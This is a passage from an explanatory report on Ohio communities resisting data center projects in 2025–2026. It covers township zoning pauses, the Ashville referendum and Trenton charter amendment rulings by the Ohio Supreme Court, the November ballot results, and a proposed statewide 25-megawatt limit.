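Amazon can also approach the townships directly. *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center. What's next?* (Halloran, 2026) reported that Amazon might do so if Trenton's voters approved the ban. Since Madison doesn't control its own zoning, Amazon would need the county's approval for that part of the site. The county's pause is due to end in mid-December unless the commissioners extend it.

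St. Clair's trustees can write their own rules, and *Three developments to watch this week in Trenton's Amazon data center fight* (Knobel, 2026) reported in October that they were considering some. Willoughby said in August that Madison was still open to an agreement. The townships have delayed Amazon's project so far, and they could still change it if the company needs their land enough to accept conditions on noise and screening.

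A city can prevent an annexation more reliably than a township can, by refusing to take the land. Whitetail Creek, a subsidiary of Singapore-based Bitdeer, bought property near Niles in 2025 and asked the city about annexation. The mayor's office said in April 2026 that the company had filed no formal petition and that the city would take no further action. A township worried about annexation therefore has reason to talk to the neighboring city council before a developer does.

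### How the township pauses compare

The lengths of township pauses differ a lot, but most boards chose a year.

| Township | Adopted | Length | Vote | Reason for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome | September 3, 2025 | 9 months | Unanimous | Complaints about noise, lighting and construction |
| Hubbard | February 10, 2026 | 12 months | 2–1 | To act before anyone applied |
| Pierce | February 11, 2026 | 8 months, later extended to May 31, 2027 | Not reported | No rules for data centers |
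| Monclova | February 17, 2026 | 12 months | Unanimous | A possible 200-acre site that Maumee might annex |
| Vienna | February 2026 | 180 days | 2–1 | To write zoning rules |
| Montgomery | June 2026 | 2 years | Unanimous | A trustee's proposal for a ban |

None of these townships appears to have stopped a project for good. Jerome Township approved data center permits after its pause began, WYSU reported, citing the Columbus Dispatch. The pause covered the "receipt, processing, issuance or approval" of zoning certificates for data centers, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Central Ohio Township Places Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). The township may have exempted earlier applications, or the pause may not have covered that type of permit.

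The manufacturers' group saw Jerome's pause as part of a growing "vilification" of data centers. Trustee Wezlynn Davis said the decision wasn't against data centers or business. WYSU (2025) reported that she objected that data centers brought few jobs and a low return, and that Union County officials had approved 10-year tax abatements for Amazon's two data centers in the township. A zoning pause gives trustees no power over tax abatements approved by the county, so it could address only part of her complaint.

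Pierce Township, southeast of Cincinnati, has used its pause most directly against a particular proposal, though it had no specific project in view when it adopted the pause. In September 2026, a San Francisco company called Crane pitched a data center near the closed Beckjord power plant. A week later, the trustees, who had recently extended the pause to February, extended it again to May 31, 2027. By then it will have lasted more than 15 months, nearly twice its original length.

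WVXU's *Pierce Township extends data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Allen Freeman, who chairs the trustees, opened that meeting by saying "we are not considering a data center". The crowd applauded, but a lawyer for Crane could quote the remark as evidence that the trustees meant to block the project rather than write rules. Freeman also said that planning staff needed more time to consult residents, and that would be a better argument in court.

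Montgomery Township has a similar weakness. The Ashland Source reported that John Keim, the trustee who drafted the pause with help from the county prosecutor's office, first proposed an outright ban and still prefers one. Hubbard Township's trustees were in a safer position because they acted before anyone had applied and planned to use the time for zoning work.

A township's pause can have a lasting effect only if the trustees replace it with good rules. Vienna Township was considering a limit of 70 decibels at the property line, according to Development Docket. A data center that met this limit could still keep its neighbors awake. The limit is barely below the 75 to 85 decibels that Bommarito gives for data centers' outdoor equipment, and it is 21 decibels above the night limit that Aurora's staff proposed, which means it allows more than 100 times the sound power.

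## Taking the decision to voters: Ashville and Trenton, Ohio

Most of the township trustees who adopted pauses shared their residents' doubts about data centers. The councils of Ashville, a village south of Columbus, and Trenton, a city in Butler County, favored projects that many of their residents opposed, so they had little reason to pause them. Ashville's council did adopt a pause, but then exempted the project residents were most worried about.

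Residents of Ashville and Trenton collected signatures to put the question to voters. Local officials rejected both petitions, and the Ohio Supreme Court overruled the officials in August and September 2026.

### Two kinds of petition

In a referendum, voters approve or reject a measure their council has already passed. Residents of an Ohio village have 30 days after the council's vote to file enough signatures to put the measure on the ballot. A measure that qualifies takes effect only if a majority of voters approves it.

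Residents can also petition to amend a city's charter, its local constitution. They write the new rule themselves, and if voters adopt it, the council can't repeal it without another public vote. Townships have no charters, so residents of Hamilton or Muhlenberg Township couldn't use this method.

| | Referendum in Ashville | Charter amendment in Trenton |
|---|---|---|
| What voters decide | Whether one council decision takes effect | Whether to add a rule to the charter |
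| Signatures needed | 35% of the village's votes in the last election for governor | 10% of the votes in the last regular city election |
| Time to collect them | 30 days | No deadline tied to a council vote |
| Valid signatures | 669 | 336 |
| Effect on later projects | None | The rule applies to all of them |

Challenging a single resolution is therefore harder than proposing a change to a city's basic law. Ashville's 669 signatures were enough, so at most 1,911 villagers can have voted in the previous election for governor (669 ÷ 0.35). Trenton has more than 8,000 registered voters, but petitioners there needed only 128 signatures.

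### What EdgeConneX offered Ashville

The developer EdgeConneX wanted to build two single-story data centers on 195 acres in Ashville, with a natural gas plant on the same land to power them. The Ohio Supreme Court's opinion identifies an EdgeConneX company as the owner of the land, although WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers* (2026) described the land as village-owned.

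Problems with the water system gave village officials a strong reason to negotiate. *How Ashville Said Yes*, an online account of the deal, describes a well that had been out of service since 2024 and soil sinking beneath a 300,000-gallon water tank. Ohio's environmental agency issued a violation notice on February 18, 2026, eight days before the village and EdgeConneX reached an agreement.

The Scioto Post put the cost of the required water and sewer work at $35 million. Bert Cline, the village administrator, warned that without the data center's money, water bills could rise by nearly $125 a month. EdgeConneX offered up to $35 million for the work and another $64 million for the local schools.

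Cline's warning was plausible. Ashville has about 4,500 people in roughly 1,800 households. An extra $125 a month from each household would raise $2.7 million a year, about the annual payment on a 20-year, $35 million loan at 4.5% interest. But this calculation leaves out grants and lower-interest state loans, so $125 is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

The company's offer was also less firm than it sounded. On April 6, the council voted 5–1 to approve a "term summary", an outline of an agreement that the two sides would negotiate later. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. McNamara-Smith v. Grube* (2026) identifies only four terms that appeared to be binding, although The Center Square called the summary a multi-million-dollar contract.

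- EdgeConneX would give the village the reports it filed with the state board that approves power plants.
- EdgeConneX would pay the village's engineering and legal costs, plus $50,000 to $100,000 for advisers.
- The village's pause on data centers would not apply to the project.
- The village would use its best efforts to approve any permit application that met its building requirements.

That list doesn't include the money for waterworks and schools. The council gave up its pause before EdgeConneX had committed to the payments that made the deal attractive.

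The council had sometimes acted against the company's wishes. It had adopted the 180-day pause earlier in the year, at a crowded meeting where many residents wore red shirts or "No Data Center" buttons, according to the Scioto Post's *Ashville Council Approves 180-Day Moratorium as Data Center Opposition Grows*. It also voted 4–2 against annexing about 400 acres of farmland connected with the project (Scioto Post's *Ashville Council Rejects Data Center Annexation*). When the deal first came before the council in March, one member said officials had to consider "the next 50 years for our kids", the Scioto Post reported.

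### An emergency that could have waited 30 days

A village measure normally takes effect 30 days after the council passes it, which gives opponents time to petition. An emergency measure takes effect immediately, and voters can't challenge it. To pass one, a council needs a two-thirds vote and must state its reasons in one section of the measure. EdgeConneX asked for emergency passage, and the council agreed, though some members had complained that the timeline was rushed.

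Three residents, Laura McNamara-Smith, Brian Meyers and Allison Meade, filed the petition signatures on May 5, a day before the deadline. April Grube, the village's fiscal officer, refused to certify the petition. She argued that voters had no right to a referendum because the resolution was both an emergency measure and an administrative act.

On August 7, the Supreme Court rejected the emergency argument. The court judges only whether a council gave a specific reason for declaring an emergency, not whether the reason was good. Ashville's council had cited the "public peace, health, and safety", which merely repeated the wording of state law. It had also said it wanted to avoid unnecessary delay to the project, but a council could say that about almost any emergency measure.

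Grube replied that voters could work out from the term summary that the reason was the village's need for EdgeConneX's money. The justices found nothing in the six-page summary to suggest that waiting 30 days would put the money at risk.

Sivaraman (2026), in *Ohio Supreme Court allows Ashville referendum against data center project*, summarized the ruling as requiring local governments to give specific reasons before they fast-track a data center. That requirement may not be very hard to meet, since in 1991 the court accepted an emergency clause that cited the lateness of the construction season.

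A 2022 case suggests that a developer can help create the emergency. Justia's *State ex rel. Halstead v. Jackson* describes landowners who reserved the right to undo an annexation if the city's zoning approval became subject to a referendum. The city passed the rezoning as an emergency measure, and the court kept it off the ballot. A company negotiating with a village could put a deadline in its offer, and the council could cite that deadline as the emergency.

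### Making a law or carrying one out

Grube's other argument was harder to dismiss. Ohio's constitution allows municipal referendums only on legislative acts. A council acts legislatively when it makes or changes a law, and administratively when it applies an existing one. Rezoning farmland for a data center is legislative, while approving a site plan that meets the zoning rules is administrative. Without this distinction, voters could block a project that followed every rule.

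Grube wrote that the resolution "did not create any law or regulation" and only approved a term sheet. That fairly describes the parts about sharing reports and paying legal bills. But the council also suspended its own pause for one company and repealed any legislation that conflicted with the deal. Since the pause was a local law, the petitioners probably had the stronger argument.

The court ruled that a fiscal officer has no authority to decide the point and left it to the county elections board. Justice Jennifer Brunner partly dissented because she wanted the court to consider the question on a fast schedule, so WYSU was not quite right to call the decision unanimous.

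The deadline for the November ballot had passed two days before the ruling. The justices ordered Grube to certify the petition anyway, because her refusal had caused the delay. The elections board then voted unanimously to let the referendum go ahead, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*.

### Who counts as an elector in Trenton?

Trenton residents had spent months opposing the 250 MW data center already under construction in the city. Some formed a group called Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance and proposed a charter amendment. The amendment would ban the construction of any data center over 25 MW within the city limits (Nissley, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in Trenton*).

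The amendment would still allow smaller data centers, although the court's opinion calls it a ban on data centers. Its limit of 25 megawatts equals the average draw of about 20,800 households. A typical hyperscale building would exceed that limit, but every data center in Eagan with a published power figure would be within it.

The group filed 464 signatures in July, and the county elections board found 336 of them valid. Trenton's charter requires signatures from "ten percent of the electors". The city council took "electors" to mean everyone entitled to vote, while the petitioners counted only those who had voted in the last city election, in November 2025.

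| Who counts as an elector | Number in November 2025 | 10%, rounded up | Result with 336 valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered voters (the council) | 8,197 | 820 | 484 too few |
| People who voted (the petitioners) | 1,277 | 128 | 208 more than needed |

The two totals differ so much because only 16% of registered voters took part in that election. By the council's count, the petitioners needed signatures equal to 64% of the people who voted. By the petitioners' count, signatures from 1.6% of registered voters would be enough to force a vote on the charter.

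The council rejected the petition on August 3. It read "elector" in the ordinary sense, and a city has reason to want a high signature threshold, since a charter should be harder to change than an ordinary law. But signatures only put an amendment on the ballot, where a majority still has to approve it.

The council's position was contrary to Ohio law in any case. The state constitution bases the percentage on the "total vote cast at the last preceding general municipal election", and the Supreme Court had applied that rule to charter petitions since 1996. The county prosecutor's office, which advised the elections board, also thought 128 signatures were enough, according to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?*

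The petitioners sued three days after the council's vote. The company building the data center joined the case on the city's side, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Municipal League filed briefs in support. They and the city argued that home rule allowed Trenton to follow its own charter and that, if the court disagreed, it should overrule its 1996 decision.

On September 1, all seven justices of the Supreme Court of Ohio agreed that Trenton's council had to send the amendment to voters. *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026) explains that home rule doesn't let a city interpret its charter in a way that conflicts with the state constitution.

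The council won a minor point about timing. Because November 3 was a state election rather than a regular city one, the court ordered that a special election be held 60 to 120 days after the council passed the necessary ordinance. The council had to pass the ordinance by September 4 for the vote to take place on November 3. It met that deadline, and the amendment appeared on the ballot as Issue 17.

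### The case for the projects

A developer that buys suitably zoned land and negotiates with an elected council can reasonably expect the council's decision to last. If voters can later overturn it, the company faces a risk it can't reduce by meeting a noise limit or designing a better building. Other developers may then demand more from a village before they offer it money.

The industry also points to the taxes it pays. An audit commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, credited data centers with $931 million in state and local taxes in Ohio in 2023, WYSU reported in February. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation put the 2024 figure at more than $1 billion, of which data centers contributed only $260 million directly.

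The direct amount is about $22 per Ohioan. EdgeConneX's offer for Ashville's water and sewers alone was worth almost $7,800 per villager. The financial argument for a data center can therefore be much stronger for the host community than for the state, if the payment is binding.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said companies were committed to covering their own energy costs and would work with communities on their concerns. Many residents doubted such promises. Angela Huffman, a farmer near Upper Sandusky who leads the watchdog group Farm Action, said she did not oppose AI or development in general but found the industry's conduct "predatory". She objected to tax abatements and to how little say residents had.

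### The vote on November 3

Trenton voters approved Issue 17, which limits new data centers to 25 megawatts, by 80% to 20% (Knobel, 2026). Turnout was probably well above the 16% of 2025, because Ohio also elected a governor that day.

All 18 Ohio communities that voted on whether to restrict data centers chose to do so, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). The article gives no separate result for Ashville, but the village was due to vote the same day, so its residents very probably rejected the EdgeConneX deal.

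| Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | Ban data centers over 25 MW | 80% in favor |
| Upper Sandusky | Ban data centers in the city | Nearly 77% in favor |
| Piqua | Ban data centers in the city | About 2 to 1 in favor |
| Village of Perry | Require a bond from data centers that accept tax incentives | More than 87% in favor |
| Wilmington | Rezone four parcels for data centers | About 80% against each |

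Piqua's voters also recalled their mayor, vice mayor and one other commissioner because the three had approved a data center for Meta a year earlier, The VW Independent reported.

The largest majority in the table was for Perry's bond, which backs up a company's promises of local tax revenue and doesn't ban anything. A similar guarantee might have made Ashville's deal easier to defend.

Nationwide, 44 of 47 local measures went against data centers, and two were still undecided a week later. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of 940 people. These results overstate national opposition, because votes tend to take place where opponents are already organized. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reported in September that residents' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled or decided. Wilmington is better evidence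 of broad opposition, because its own leaders called the vote and lost badly.

The day after the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "good actor pledge". Its members, including the developers QTS and Vantage, promised to operate transparently, invest in their communities and avoid straining local power and water systems.

### What the results change in Trenton and Ashville

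Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, reported that the result blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for Amazon and cast doubt on the Prologis data center that was under construction. Trenton had already withdrawn its annexation petition in September. The city could still annex the land, but nobody could build a data center larger than 25 MW on it.

Prologis's project is ten times the new limit. The amendment prohibits construction, but work on the project began long before the vote, and Ohio courts generally protect builders who obtained their permits under earlier rules. Prologis can probably finish any building that already has its permits, but a later phase that still needs them is at greater risk. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

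In Ashville, a vote against the resolution cancels the term summary, including the exemption from the pause and the village's promise to help with permits. The vote doesn't ban data centers or rezone the site, which the Scioto Post described as already zoned. The council adopted its 180-day pause before April 6, so the pause would have expired by about election day unless the council extended it.

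EdgeConneX might therefore be able to apply for permits under the ordinary rules, without paying for the waterworks. Ashville could end up with the data center but not the $35 million, and it has to make the repairs either way. Residents who wanted to keep the project out would also have needed a zoning change or a lasting ban. Neither EdgeConneX nor the village appears to have announced what it will do next.

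Upper Sandusky's ban produced a clearer result. Smartland Energy had proposed a 150 MW gas plant there that would sell power to a data center next door. Two days after the vote, the company said it respected the outcome and would take time to reflect. It did not suggest the project would continue.

### The attempt at a statewide limit

Volunteers led by residents of Brown and Adams counties tried to put a similar limit in Ohio's constitution. Their amendment would prohibit building data centers with an "aggregate power demand exceeding 25 megawatts", according to Ballotpedia News' *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*. The word "aggregate" should make it harder for a developer to avoid the limit by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

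Ohio's Ballot Board cleared the amendment on April 2, 2026. WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) reported that organizers then needed more than 413,000 valid signatures, from at least half of the state's 88 counties, by July 1. That meant almost 4,600 a day for 90 days. If officials had rejected signatures at the same rate as in Trenton, volunteers would have had to collect about 6,300 a day.

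The amendment did not reach the 2026 ballot. Its organizers, now called Conserve Ohio, are aiming for 2027. In November, nine communities, including Trenton, passed local measures modeled on the amendment.

A statewide limit would protect places that local petitions can't, such as townships without zoning. It would also stop a community from accepting a large data center that its residents wanted. Conserve Ohio has meanwhile asked legislators to pass a 12-month statewide pause on all data center development before the end of 2026. They do not appear to have done so as of early December.
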